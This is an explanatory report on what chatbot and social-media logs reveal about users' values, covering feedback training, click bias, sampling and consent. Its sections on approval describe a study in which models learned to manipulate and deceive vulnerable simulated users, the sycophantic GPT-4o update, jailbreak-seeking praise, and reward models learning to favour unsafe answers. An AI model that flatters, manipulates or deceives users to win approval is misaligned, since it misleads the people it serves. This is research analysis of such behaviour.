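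They prove that the most engaging content can differ from the most beneficial content in only two ways. It may be more moreish, meaning harder to stop consuming, or it may hold people's interest for longer while giving them less from each item, like a long series of instructional videos when one short video would do. Chatbots could have both problems. A conversation may run longer because the chatbot ends every answer with a tempting offer, or because it needs six attempts to fix a spreadsheet.

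More engagement means more benefit, or close to it, when nothing on the platform is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable. If more moreish items are also more valuable, engagement and benefit can rise together at first and then diverge. A platform could find out which situation it is in by asking some users how long they want to spend there and comparing their answers with the logs.

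The model avoids Armstrong and Mindermann's result by making the normative assumption that the reflective self's preferences are the person's real ones. That seems right for someone who keeps scrolling at 3 am and hates it, but less obviously right for someone who plans to work all evening, jokes with friends online instead and is glad they did. Franklin and colleagues point out that some people feel their true preferences emerge in the more emotional parts of their lives. They argue that developers need to consider people's *meta-preferences*, or preferences about their own preferences, such as wanting to be less drawn to gossip.

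*Recommended Selves* (2026) argues that nobody can infer meta-preferences from behavioural data. It quotes Schuster and Lazar's example of a person who clicks on headlines about faded celebrities but would rather not be tempted by them. Someone who welcomes the temptation could have the same click history.

Some users try to change what the system infers about them. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) describes a person who wants calm music while working but lets other music play for longer once it starts. To get calm music, they have to resist the other music so that the algorithm stops recommending it. Their log then partly records an attempt to train the algorithm, which a researcher could easily mistake for a change in taste.

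### What Twitter's users said they wanted

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues tested whether a system trained on behaviour gives people what they say they want. Twitter's algorithm at the time ranked tweets by predicting whether a user would reply, retweet, linger for at least two minutes or engage in several other ways. In its own experiments, Twitter had found that people spent more time on the site with this ranking than when tweets appeared in chronological order.

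In February 2023, 806 American users installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown them. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts each person followed. Participants then saw both sets mixed together in random order and said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one. The table shows how the algorithm's tweets differed from the most recent ones, in standard deviations:

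| Measure | Difference |
|---|---|
| Reader wants to see tweets like this, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like this, political tweets | −0.18 |
| Anger expressed by the author, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed by the author, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Hostility towards the reader's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about their political opponents after reading | −0.17 |

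People liked the algorithm's tweets slightly more overall, but they liked its political tweets less than the ones they would have seen without it. If the ratings followed a bell curve, the overall difference of 0.06 would mean that a random tweet from the algorithm would be rated higher than a random recent tweet about 52% of the time, a tiny improvement for a system with so much data about its users. For political tweets, the figure would be about 45%.

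One likely reason that people's behaviour differs from their stated preferences is that the same behaviour can express opposite attitudes. A person may reply to a tweet because they love it or it makes them furious, and an algorithm that counts both as engagement will show them more tweets that infuriate them. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) says that researchers have extensively documented this gap on social media but know far less about it among users aged 18 to 24.

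The experiment tested an algorithm's predictions and didn't compare each person's ratings with their own clicks on the same tweets, so some of the gap could come from bad predictions rather than from a conflict between what people do and what they say they want. Participants also had to judge about 20 tweets in a row, which is more deliberate than scrolling. They were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in a national election survey.

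Milli and colleagues then reordered the roughly 20 tweets by what each person said they wanted to see, and kept the top ten. The result was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's selection, but almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the reader's political opponents and less hostility towards the reader's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. People's enjoyment of political hostility therefore seems to be partly a considered preference as well as an impulse, at least when they choose from tweets like these. An algorithm had selected about half of the tweets for the reactions they were likely to provoke, so people might have chosen civil disagreement if more of it had been available.

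## What do models learn when they are trained on users' reactions?

Twitter's algorithm learned from replies and retweets, which a reader may send out of delight or anger. Chatbot users often put their reactions into words, so a developer can see what was wrong with a reply, not just that something was wrong. Several research teams have trained models on such reactions, and they disagree about how much it helps.

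### From a complaint to a training example

Suppose the tenant asks a chatbot for a letter to the landlord, gets a draft full of apologies and types, "Less grovelling." A developer can turn this into training data in four steps:

1. A classifier reads the conversation and marks the tenant's second message as a reaction, not a new request.
2. The classifier labels the reaction as positive or negative, and often gives it a type. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, use one positive type, praise, and four negative ones: rephrasing the request, saying that the reply is wrong, saying how to correct it, and asking for something it left out.
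3. Software attaches the label to the reply just before it, here the apologetic draft. This is sometimes a mistake, because people also complain about earlier replies.
4. The developer trains a model on the result. The simplest method uses only the label and makes replies like the draft less likely. Another has a model rewrite the draft to meet the complaint, and then trains on the rewrite.

Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, train on the rewrite and the original as a pair. Let *a* be the logarithm of how many times more likely the rewrite has become since training began, and *b* the same for the original. Training adjusts the model to bring

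*P* = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−β(*a* − *b*)))

as close to 1 as it can across all the pairs. If the rewrite becomes twice as likely and the original half as likely, *a* − *b* is 1.386, and with β = 1, *P* rises from 0.5 to 0.8.

This is the noisy-choice formula for two options, with *a* and *b* in place of the rewards. The method therefore treats the tenant as having compared two letters and chosen the second, though the tenant never saw the second one. A model wrote it afterwards, guessing at what "less grovelling" meant, and the tenant might have found it rude.

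### What search engines learned about clicks

Search engineers had a similar problem with clicks. Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2005), in *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback*, had Cornell students answer ten questions using Google while equipment tracked their eyes. The students looked at the first two results about equally often but clicked the first far more. That could simply mean that Google puts the best result first, so the researchers secretly swapped the top two results for some students. Judges separately decided which result looked more relevant. Adding together the cases with and without the swap gives:

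| Result the judges preferred | Student clicked only the first | Student clicked only the second |
|---|---|---|
| First | 34 | 2 |
| Second | 15 | 9 |

Students still favoured the first result when the second was better. If position made no difference, the second row would be roughly the reverse of the first. The figures come from only 11 students, but the pattern is clear. The other results on the page also affected what students clicked. When Joachims and colleagues reversed the whole ranking, students clicked on less relevant results on average, because they were choosing from worse results near the top.

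So a click can show that a person prefers a page to the ones they skipped, but not that the page is good. People mostly read down the list, so someone who skips the second result and clicks the third has probably seen both and prefers the third. Preferences inferred this way matched the judges' 80.8% of the time, while the judges agreed with each other 89.5% of the time. The method worked just as well on the reversed rankings.

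Another rule assumes that people prefer the result they clicked to the next one down. Its accuracy was even higher, at 84.1%, but a person who always clicked the top result would have scored 62.4%, because Google's order was usually right. On the reversed rankings, the rule's accuracy fell to 70%. The rule mostly produces evidence that the existing ranking is correct, whatever people think of that ranking.

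A later article, *Evaluating the accuracy of implicit feedback from clicks and query reformulations*, found that comparisons of this kind also hold up across a chain of reworded searches, which is the closest search comes to a conversation. In most chats, though, the user sees only one reply, so there are no other options to skip. The user compares the reply with whatever they had in mind, which the log doesn't record unless they describe it.

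### How often do users react?

Jin and colleagues had GPT-4o sort the user messages in WildChat:

| Type of message | Share |
|---|---|
| First request in a conversation | 27.1% |
| New request | 40.4% |
| Another attempt, with feedback | 26.5% |
| Another attempt, without feedback | 4.8% |
| Praise | 1.25% |

Users send about 25 repeated attempts for every message of praise. After the fifth turn, attempts with feedback make up 83% of messages. Liu, Zhang and Choi labelled 109 conversations by hand and found even more feedback, including in 30 of the 34 second messages from WildChat. However, the full dataset has many conversations that end after one reply, and their sample had none.

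Long conversations are full of complaints partly because satisfied people stop typing, but people who give up stop typing too. If a tenant asks a model to write a letter and leaves after the first draft, the log looks the same whether they copied the draft or gave up and wrote the letter themselves.

Finding the reactions automatically is also hard. When Liu, Zhang and Choi used GPT-4o-mini to find feedback in whole conversations, about four in ten of the messages it flagged were not feedback, and it missed nearly two-thirds of the actual feedback. Newer models would probably do better, but much of the published work depends on classifiers of about this quality.

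Reactions look much rarer when measured as a share of conversations. In the Rutgers panel, 19% of political conversations contain one. *The elusive verification*, a Rutgers University working paper, adds that users asked for evidence in 0.22% of them and brought in an outside source in 0.36%.

In 80% of disputes over an answer, users mostly asserted a view they already held. Disputes are therefore poor evidence that an answer was wrong, though they are decent evidence of what users believe. A developer who treats every dispute as a sign of a bad answer will train the model to agree with users' existing politics.

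Users may be more careful than these figures suggest. People surveyed in *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) reported double-checking AI answers to a moderate degree. Someone who checks an answer in another browser tab leaves no trace of it in the chat, and they may never come back to complain if the answer is wrong.

### Does training on reactions improve the model?

Liu, Zhang and Choi tested this with two small open models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B. For each version of the training data they took 20,000 conversations and had GPT-4o-mini, a stronger model, write new replies. Sometimes it saw the user's complaint and sometimes it saw only the original request. They then tested the trained models on MT-Bench, which has 80 short questions written by people for the purpose, and on 500 longer and more complicated requests from WildBench. GPT-4 graded the answers. These are the results with WildChat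 data:

| Training | MT-Bench: Vicuna | MT-Bench: Mistral | WildBench: Vicuna | WildBench: Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| Positive and negative labels only | 6.15 | 5.08 | 24.3 | 11.7 |
| New replies to random requests | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| New replies to requests that drew complaints, complaint hidden | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| The same requests, complaint shown | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

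Showing GPT-4o-mini the complaint gave the best scores on the short questions but poor scores on the long requests. With LMSYS data, the complaints again lowered both WildBench scores and raised only Vicuna's MT-Bench score. Most of Mistral's improvement came from copying a stronger model, which needs no user feedback.

Liu, Zhang and Choi suggest that a model trained on complaints learns to guess at unspoken wishes. Guessing is useful when a request is vague, but WildBench requests mostly spell out what the person wants, and guessing makes the model worse at following them. This is plausible because the model learns to answer the tenant's *first* message with the letter that the tenant asked for only in the second. Another tenant who types the same first message may have wanted the apologies.

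Jin and colleagues got better results by taking into account which user was complaining. They had a model summarise each user's past conversations in a short *persona*, such as "likes statistics and concrete evidence," and trained Llama-3.1-8B, another small open model, to use it. One version learned from rewrites based on users' complaints. The other, which needed no complaints, wrote 64 replies to each request, and a *reward model* (a program that scores replies) picked the best and worst for the user's persona.

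In the main test, OpenAI's o3 compared each model's replies with ChatGPT's original ones, judging them as the user might. It preferred Llama's replies 32.5% of the time before training and 52.0% after training on the rewrites, or 54.9% if Llama was also given a persona when answering. In a small study, ten people preferred the trained Llama's replies to the original Llama's 72.6% of the time without the persona and 74.0% with it.

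Rewrites that ignored the complaints raised the score to 46.3% on their own, so the complaints and personas together account for less than a third of the improvement to 52.0%. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a general test that isn't tailored to particular users, the complaints made almost no difference (35.2% against 34.7%). Users' reactions seem most useful for pleasing the same users again.

Two other details weaken the result as evidence about learning from people. Jin and colleagues replaced ChatGPT's replies in the WildChat conversations with Llama's but kept the users' messages, so the complaints in the training data were originally about different replies. They also used reward models to discard poor examples. The gain on the user-based test was 23.4 points with this filter but only 2.5 without it, so it depended heavily on which users' complaints the reward models kept.

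The personas also concern style more than values. Of 5,000 WildChat users, 84.5% seemed to prefer a serious tone and 77.1% a clear structure. Knowing these preferences may help a chatbot write a better letter to a user's landlord, but it reveals very little about what the user thinks they owe the landlord.

### Do the tests miss the benefit?

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that feedback works and that the tests are at fault. They planted errors in good answers, for example by reversing cause and effect or deleting a crucial condition from a computer command. They then asked two models to improve the answers, with and without simulated feedback about the error. They did the same with 1,000 real complaints from public chat datasets. A stronger model judged whether each new answer fixed the problem:

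| Problem and model | Fixed without feedback | Fixed with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Planted error, Gemini 3 Flash | 86.3% | 95.6% |
| Planted error, Qwen3-8B | 42.7% | 77.9% |
| Real complaint, Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 89% |
| Real complaint, Qwen3-8B | 26% | 53% |

They then showed the judge both new answers, without mentioning the complaint, and asked which was better. For the real complaints, the judge generally preferred the answer written *without* feedback. Even when only the answer written with feedback had fixed the problem, the judge chose it just 34% of the time for Gemini and 54% for Qwen. Models were also worse at recognising corrections they couldn't have made themselves.

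This is a serious objection to studies that rely on a model as the judge, including Liu, Zhang and Choi's, but it doesn't fully overturn them. Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested whether feedback on an answer helps improve that same answer, and a model that has read a complaint has an advantage at fixing it. They didn't train a model and test whether it did better with the next person. Their figures are also less reliable for real complaints than for planted errors. When people checked the judge's decisions about what had been fixed, agreement (kappa) was 0.81 for planted errors and only 0.24 for real complaints.

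The feedback that Don-Yehiya and colleagues left out matters more for learning values. They wanted only feedback that should apply to everyone who asks the same question, and a model classified 47.9% of the real cases as meeting that standard. In their example of feedback that doesn't, a user asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. Dropping this makes sense for general training, since most people who ask for pasta don't want a vegan recipe. But "it should be vegan" may be the only message in the conversation that expresses a value. A model trained on a log filtered this way learns to correct its mistakes but misses much of what it could have learned about how people differ.

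### What approval rewards

Praise is an even less reliable guide than complaints. In both WildChat and LMSYS, Liu, Zhang and Choi found that requests followed by praise were slightly more toxic than random ones. When they read examples, they found users praising the chatbot for going along with requests it should have refused. In many of the LMSYS examples, users were trying to get round the model's safety training and praised it to encourage it to continue, which a classifier that labels "Great job!" as positive can't distinguish from gratitude.

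Votes between two replies avoid some of this ambiguity, but they reward unsafe answers too. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, developed a way of finding out what voters reward without deciding beforehand what to look for. A program finds recurring differences between the paired replies, a language model describes each difference in words, and a regression estimates how much it changes a reply's chance of winning, allowing for length. They applied this to seven datasets. Some of the results are:

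| Dataset | Feature of the reply | Change in win rate, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| Chatbot Arena | Uses headings, lists and bold type | +19 |
| Chatbot Arena | Avoids sexual role-play or descriptions | −14 |
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |

Arena's visitors and HH-RLHF's annotators wanted chatbots to respond to harmful requests in opposite ways. Developers often mix such datasets, so the model learns from both.

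The votes against sustainability could easily be misread as dislike of environmentalism. But 75% of the annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left, and when Movva and colleagues read the examples, they concluded that sustainability was irrelevant to most of the questions. A model trained on these votes might still learn to avoid sustainability when someone asks about it.

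Votes also can't reveal a preference about anything the two replies share. If both replies to a question about marriage take a secular view, a vote between them can't show whether the voter would have preferred a religious one.

Movva and colleagues trained a reward model on Arena data to see how the votes against refusals would affect it. On a safety test where guessing would score 25%, the model scored 8.9%, so it had learned to prefer the unsafe answers. They then reversed the votes in the 1,000 pairs where this pattern was strongest, and the score rose to 46.2% with no loss on the other parts of the test.

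Reversing the votes was probably right, but it replaced the voters' choices with the researchers' judgement and didn't uncover what the voters valued. Someone who comes to Arena to see what a model will agree to may well vote for the reply with bomb-making instructions and still be horrified at the idea of a chatbot that gives them to everybody. The votes record only which reply people chose, and nobody asked them how a chatbot should answer the public.

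### The GPT-4o update

Researchers had warned that training on approval could cause more serious problems than bad style. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained models to win good ratings from simulated users, and the models learned to manipulate and deceive those users. Even when only 2% of the simulated users were susceptible, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving normally with the rest. It was unclear at the time how much of this would apply to real people.

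In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

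A small calculation shows how ratings could do this. Suppose 1,000 people get a frank reply about a quarrel with their partner, and another 1,000 get a flattering one:

| Reply | Thumbs up | Thumbs down | No rating | Positive share of ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank | 30 | 20 | 950 | 60% |
| Flattering | 50 | 10 | 940 | 83% |

Training on these ratings favours flattery because of 110 people out of 2,000. The others might have been grateful for the frank reply a month later, but the rating came within seconds. OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

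Before release, OpenAI's standard evaluations of the update generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, and the company gave more weight to the users' response. It began rolling the update back on 28 April, within four days of starting to release it.

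The user trial was unlikely to reveal the problem. It measured thumbs up and down, choices between replies and how much people used the model, which are much the same kinds of approval used in training. A model that had learned to get approval would therefore do well in the trial. The experts noticed something because they judged the model by a different standard.

The episode confirms that real users' ratings can reward a model for telling people what they want to hear, but it doesn't isolate the ratings as the cause, because OpenAI changed several things at once. OpenAI also called its explanation an early assessment. It described a general shift in behaviour, whereas Williams and colleagues' model singled out vulnerable users.

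OpenAI said afterwards that it would block releases over problems of this kind even when user trials look good, and would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. The second change should help with advice that people regret within a week, but it is less certain to help with a chatbot that people keep returning to against their better judgement.

### When the log records the model's own influence

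Once a developer trains a model on users' reactions, those reactions partly shape the next set of logs. For example, suppose a search engine shows two equally good pages, and whichever is on top gets 80% of the clicks. After 1,000 searches, the top page has 800 clicks and the other has 200. If the engine ranks by clicks, it will treat the top page as four times as popular and keep it there, and further searches will seem to confirm that ranking.

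A chatbot can influence the user's request as well as the reaction, as when Karnam and colleagues' donors followed directions that ChatGPT had proposed. If a chatbot ends its answers about job applications by offering to make the letter "more confident," many people will accept. The log then contains many requests for confident letters, a developer trains the next model on them, and that model writes confidently without being asked. People who wanted a modest letter now have to say so, and those who don't will appear content.

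Users adapt as well. Jin and colleagues expect people to give more feedback once they know that models learn from it. Some would presumably also exaggerate their feedback, as people already do when they praise a chatbot to get it to break its rules.

The mix of users can change even if nobody's opinion does. Suppose 60 of 100 users like being flattered and 40 dislike it, and each flattering update drives away 30% of the remaining users who dislike it. After two updates, about 20 of the 40 are left, so the share of users who like flattery has risen from 60% to 75%, and a developer looking only at the logs would see approval growing.

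Memory creates a smaller feedback loop within one person's account. ChatGPT can draw on earlier conversations when it answers, and OpenAI saw this make sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. A user who once complained about a colleague may get a more sympathetic answer the next time, complain more freely, and leave a history that suggests a deep and lasting grievance.

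Developers can measure these effects by randomly varying what the model does. If a search engine swaps the two equally good pages half the time, each ends up with about 500 clicks. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (CITP Blog, 2026) describes a similar test of memory. Just before the midterms, Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy asked 160 Americans to put the same election questions to their own ChatGPT accounts, twice with memory on and twice with it off. Asking twice shows how much the answers vary when the setting stays the same, so any further difference between on and off comes from what ChatGPT has stored about the person.

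A developer could do the same with the offer to make letters more confident, by withholding it from a random half of users and counting how many of them ask for confidence unprompted. That would remove the effect of the offer, but not the effect of the previous two years, in which the same people had read hundreds of the chatbot's letters and may have come to think that good letters sound like that.

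## Whose values would the logs count, and with whose consent?

Even if developers could remove a chatbot's influence on its users, they would still learn only from people who use it, and mostly from the heaviest users.

### Who is missing

The largest missing group is people who don't use chatbots. Some have no reliable internet connection, but others avoid chatbots because they distrust the companies or think people should write their own letters. Chat logs therefore leave out many of the people who object to chatbots most strongly.

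People who use a chatbot only at work are often missing too. OpenAI's counts, for example, leave out a nurse who uses only her hospital's licensed chatbot. They also leave out anyone who has opted out of having their chats used for training.

Even the people in one company's logs may do much of their typing elsewhere. Sehgal and colleagues studied the ChatGPT histories of 408 research workers, 76.5% of whom used another chatbot more than once a month. If someone asks ChatGPT about spreadsheets and a Character.AI character about heartbreak, ChatGPT's logs will contain only the questions about spreadsheets.

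Language also affects whose values are counted. *AI Fiction in the Wild* covers only the English half of WildChat, and Phang and colleagues excluded users whose chats were not mostly in English. Including other languages helps only if the classifier works equally well in them. If English and Yoruba speakers both mention their faith in 10% of conversations, but a classifier detects 90% of the English mentions and 60% of the Yoruba ones, the Yoruba speakers will appear a third less religious (6% against 9%).

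When pollsters reach too few people from a group, they give more weight to the ones they do reach. Only four of Karnam and colleagues' 300 donors were 65 or older. If that age group makes up a fifth of adults, each of the four would have to count as 15 people. All four also liked ChatGPT enough to have used it at least 100 times, so giving them more weight would still leave out the values of older people who have never tried it.

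### Two people with 80% of the conversations

Now take a log with 100 users. Two of them have 400 conversations each and the other 98 have two each, which makes 996 conversations. The influence of the two heavy users depends on how the developer counts:

| Method | Share belonging to the two heavy users |
|---|---|
| Count every conversation | 80% |
| Weight each person by the square root of their conversations | 22% |
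| Count at most ten conversations per person | 9% |
| Count each person once | 2% |

If the two heavy users want blunt answers and the other 98 users want gentle ones, a model trained on every conversation will learn to be blunt.

Real logs can be this lopsided. *AI Fiction in the Wild* found that 34% of WildChat's 573,453 English conversations asked for fiction, including role-play and erotica. But about 2% of the people who asked for fiction, roughly 200 of an estimated 10,000, produced over 80% of those conversations, or more than 156,000. When the researchers kept only one conversation per user, fiction's share fell to 7.1%.

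The classifier probably isn't the problem, since it agreed closely with three human readers on 300 conversations. Counting the people is harder because WildChat records scrambled internet addresses, and someone who chats at home and in a library has two. The researchers merged addresses in the same state with very similar prompts, which may sometimes have combined several people using the same template into one prolific user.

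Some of the heaviest users ask for the same story again and again. One made more than 30 similar requests about Meredith Lexington, a news editor who travels back to the 1990s to stop her mother's forced marriage. The researchers think that many of these users simply enjoy the variations. This user may just like time travel stories, but a developer who counted every request would record more than 30 separate objections to forced marriage.

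Heavy users have more at stake in how the chatbot behaves, and a model that suits them will suit most of its conversations. This is a reasonable argument for giving them more weight on tone or formatting. It is much weaker for values, particularly where the model's behaviour affects people other than the user, because one person repeating a standard doesn't make it more widely held.

Keeping one conversation per person has a drawback too, since it discards the repetition that helps to distinguish a value from a passing mood. A better method is to estimate each person's values from everything they have written, and then count each person once. But that requires a file on each user, which many people don't want a company to have.

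### Who agrees to donate

Donation lets researchers build such files with permission, but most people don't give it. Sehgal and colleagues used histories from an earlier study, which 767 of 2,884 eligible people (27%) completed and donated to. In Zhang and colleagues' survey of Character.AI users, 21% donated.

Sehgal and colleagues asked 767 people who had already donated their ChatGPT chats to share their Prolific study records too, and found only small differences between the 425 who agreed and the 342 who didn't. The median person who agreed had 0.252 ChatGPT conversations a day, compared with 0.259 for the median person who didn't, and the two groups were similar in age, gender and ethnicity. This is some reassurance that the second request didn't skew the sample, but it doesn't show whether the 2,117 eligible people who never donated their chats differ from those who did.

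Other comparisons show larger gaps. Only 7.6% of the 408 workers were 55 or older, compared with 17.4% in the same team's survey of Prolific workers, although the survey also included people who rarely use ChatGPT. Hicke and Tomlinson's comparison with Copilot showed that WildChat's volunteers also differed from ordinary chatbot users. The most useful comparison would be between people who agreed to a request for their chats and people who refused it. Neither result makes that comparison, and researchers don't have the chats of those who refused.

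Suppose 10% of the 767 donors had written about losing their religious faith. The share among all 2,884 eligible people could then be anything from 2.7%, if no non-donors had, to 76%, if all of them had. Neither extreme is likely. But if non-donors were only twice as likely as donors to have written about it, the true share would be 17%, and a larger sample of donors wouldn't reveal the error.

### When people think someone is watching

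In 2006, AOL released three months of searches by about 650,000 users, intending them for researchers, without giving the users a chance to refuse. Reporters could identify Thelma Arnold because a single number linked all her searches. By the time AOL's chief technology officer resigned, other people had copied the files. Removing the numbers would have made Arnold much safer, but researchers could not then have told which searches came from the same person, and so could not have learned much about anyone's values.

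People may also change what they type once they know others can see it. In June 2013, Edward Snowden's leaks revealed how much internet traffic the US government was monitoring. In *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, Marthews and Tucker compared Google searches before and after the leaks in the United States and other countries. They had people rate how sensitive each search term was. Searches fell for terms that raters thought might get them into trouble with the US government. Outside the United States, searches for personally sensitive terms fell as well.

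*Chilling Effects* (Penney, 2016) found a similar change on Wikipedia. Views of 48 articles on terrorism-related subjects dropped by roughly a quarter after the leaks. This was not a randomized experiment, and the Boston Marathon bombing that April had probably raised interest in terrorism, so some of the fall might have happened anyway. Still, the two studies found drops using different sites and methods, and the drop in Marthews and Tucker's data was concentrated in the searches that people had most reason to hide. If the effect is real, it distorts logs most on the subjects where they are supposed to be better than surveys.

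In WildChat, 10% of the English conversations were sexually explicit, even though users had to agree twice to the collection of their chats and the second pop-up said the data "may be published or shared." Some people also typed in private details that the software failed to remove. Some users may not have read the pop-up. Presumably others didn't mind, and people who did mind closed the page. A warning can therefore make the users who remain less typical, even if their conversations are still frank.

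### What users think of sharing

Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, surveyed 300 American ChatGPT users, 82% of whom called chatbot conversations sensitive or highly sensitive. Respondents rated these conversations as more sensitive than emails but less so than texts and phone calls. On average, they doubted that their chats would stay private, but many used ChatGPT for private matters, including health (47%) and personal finances (35%).

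Each participant then read 30 short scenarios in which someone shared their ChatGPT conversations. The researchers randomly varied who received the chats, why, which chats they were and what safeguards applied. Participants rated how far they agreed that the use was appropriate, from 0 to 100, with 50 as neutral:

| Scenario | Estimated rating or change |
|---|---|
| Asked for consent in advance, chats anonymised, personal details removed | 41.4 |
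| Told about the collection but not asked | −0.4 (no clear difference) |
| Not told | −4.2 |
| Personal details left in | −2.0 |
| Chats not anonymised | −1.4 |

Even with every safeguard, the average rating was below neutral, and removing them all lowered it only to about 34. In the scenarios, however, users were described as being *asked* for consent, not as giving it, so some participants may have imagined refusing and having their chats shared anyway. That might also explain why asking users scored no better than telling them.

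The recipient of the chats and the purpose of sharing them made no detectable difference to people's ratings. People rated sharing with a hospital much like sharing with a big technology company, and sharing to train future AI models much like sharing to fight terrorism. Purpose did matter when Tran and colleagues asked about it directly. People's willingness to have their chat history used averaged 63 out of 100 for personalising a chatbot's answers and 33 for moderating their social media. The effect may not have appeared in the scenarios because, by the thirtieth, participants were just looking for the words "consent" and "anonymized."

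### Twenty million chats in court

A copyright case has shown how little control users have over later uses of their chats. The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023, and other publishers joined it. They wanted ChatGPT logs to see how often the chatbot reproduced their articles. In May 2025 the court ordered OpenAI to keep logs that it would otherwise have deleted, and the court lifted that requirement in the autumn. The publishers asked for 120 million conversations, and the parties settled on a sample of 20 million with identifying details removed.

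OpenAI (2025) then argued in a December filing that handing over the whole sample was "irreconcilable" with the requirement that demands for evidence be proportionate. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order on 5 January 2026. According to MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026), Stein found that the magistrate judge had "adequately balanced" users' privacy against the relevance of the logs. National Law Review's *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (2026) explains that the order covered all 20 million conversations, not just those involving the publishers' work.

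The publishers now have the logs, but the two sides disagree about how useful the sample is. In a request for sanctions, News Plaintiffs (2026) state that OpenAI first delivered it with 19 billion redactions, or nearly a thousand per conversation, and that the magistrate judge called the result unusable. In January, OpenAI supplied a version with fewer redactions. The publishers also say that OpenAI replaced about a tenth of the conversations they had selected, partly because it had deleted the originals, and that billions of other chats are gone, including ones that users deleted or held in a temporary mode. According to Darth Sahara (2026), in *OpenAI оказалась под угрозой жёстких санкций из-за сокрытия улик*, OpenAI says the accusations that it hid evidence are false.

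In March 2026 the magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million more logs, as Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports. OpenAI has started using the sample of 20 million chats in its defence. PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026) describes an October filing in which the company's expert found only 24 word-for-word copies in the sample. The publishers were still waiting for a ruling on the main claims in early November, according to Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026).

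The dispute over redactions also matters outside copyright, because removing enough detail to protect people can hide why they wrote. "My [redacted] wants me to move back to [redacted]" could be about a mother or an employer, and a researcher studying family loyalty needs to know which.

Some users are also disputing in court what they agreed to. In one privacy suit, OpenAI argues that the plaintiff accepted terms allowing it to disclose prompts to third parties, according to MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026). In another, two users allege that outside companies review conversations without consent, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. Whatever the courts decide, accepting a company's terms is poor evidence that someone wanted their chats to help set a model's values.

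### Can logs stay candid if people consent?

People are candid in queries and chats partly because they don't expect anyone to use what they write as evidence about their values. If a developer tells users that their chats will help decide how a model should behave, some will become guarded and others may start writing to influence the model. If the developer doesn't tell them, it is using their private messages for a purpose they never accepted, and it can continue only until a leak or lawsuit makes the practice public.

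One reply is that developers need only totals, as with Clio. Reporting only totals greatly reduces the risk to any one person, and many people would probably accept it. But someone can object to the purpose even if nobody reads their messages, and the rules that protect individuals also remove small groups from the results. If a company reports only on groups of at least 100 users, a religious minority with 60 members in the sample won't appear as a group.

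Opt-in panels get permission, but members of a panel like the one at Rutgers know that researchers will see what they type next. Donating old chats mostly avoids this problem, though the advantage would shrink if donation became common enough for people to expect it. A donor's consent also doesn't cover other people in the chats, such as a landlord whose emails a tenant pasted in.

Asking people to consent to a stated purpose is more demanding. A developer would have to tell users that it wants to learn how a chatbot should treat people, let them leave out whole subjects such as health, and ask again before using the chats for anything else. Many users would refuse, so the sample would be smaller and less typical. Asking is often still worthwhile for learning values, because the developer can check with volunteers whether it has understood them, which is hard to do with people who don't know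 it has been reading their chats.

Researchers could estimate how much asking for permission in advance reduces candour. They could ask one random group for permission before a month of chatting and another group afterwards, then compare what the two groups wrote about. Some people in the second group would refuse because of what they had already written, so the comparison would probably underestimate the reduction.

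## Is asking people directly better, and can the two kinds of evidence be combined?

A developer that has to ask people for permission to read their chats could also ask them what they value. People can describe ideals they don't live up to and say which of two conflicting aims should take priority. They can also answer questions about situations they have never been in. For example, someone who has never written a reference for a friend can still say whether a chatbot should help people exaggerate one.

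But people don't have to act on their answers. Someone can tell a researcher that they would give up a convenient app to protect their privacy, and then keep using the app. Economists call the gap between what people say they would do and what they do *hypothetical bias*. *Combining stated and revealed preferences, matched and unmatched* (Méango, Henry and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a long-running survey of older Americans. In 2016, respondents under 65 estimated how likely they were to be working in two years if their health was good, and if it was poor. Their answers implied that poor health would raise the chance of being out of work by about 24 percentage points. Estimates based on whether people were actually working in 2018 were smaller.

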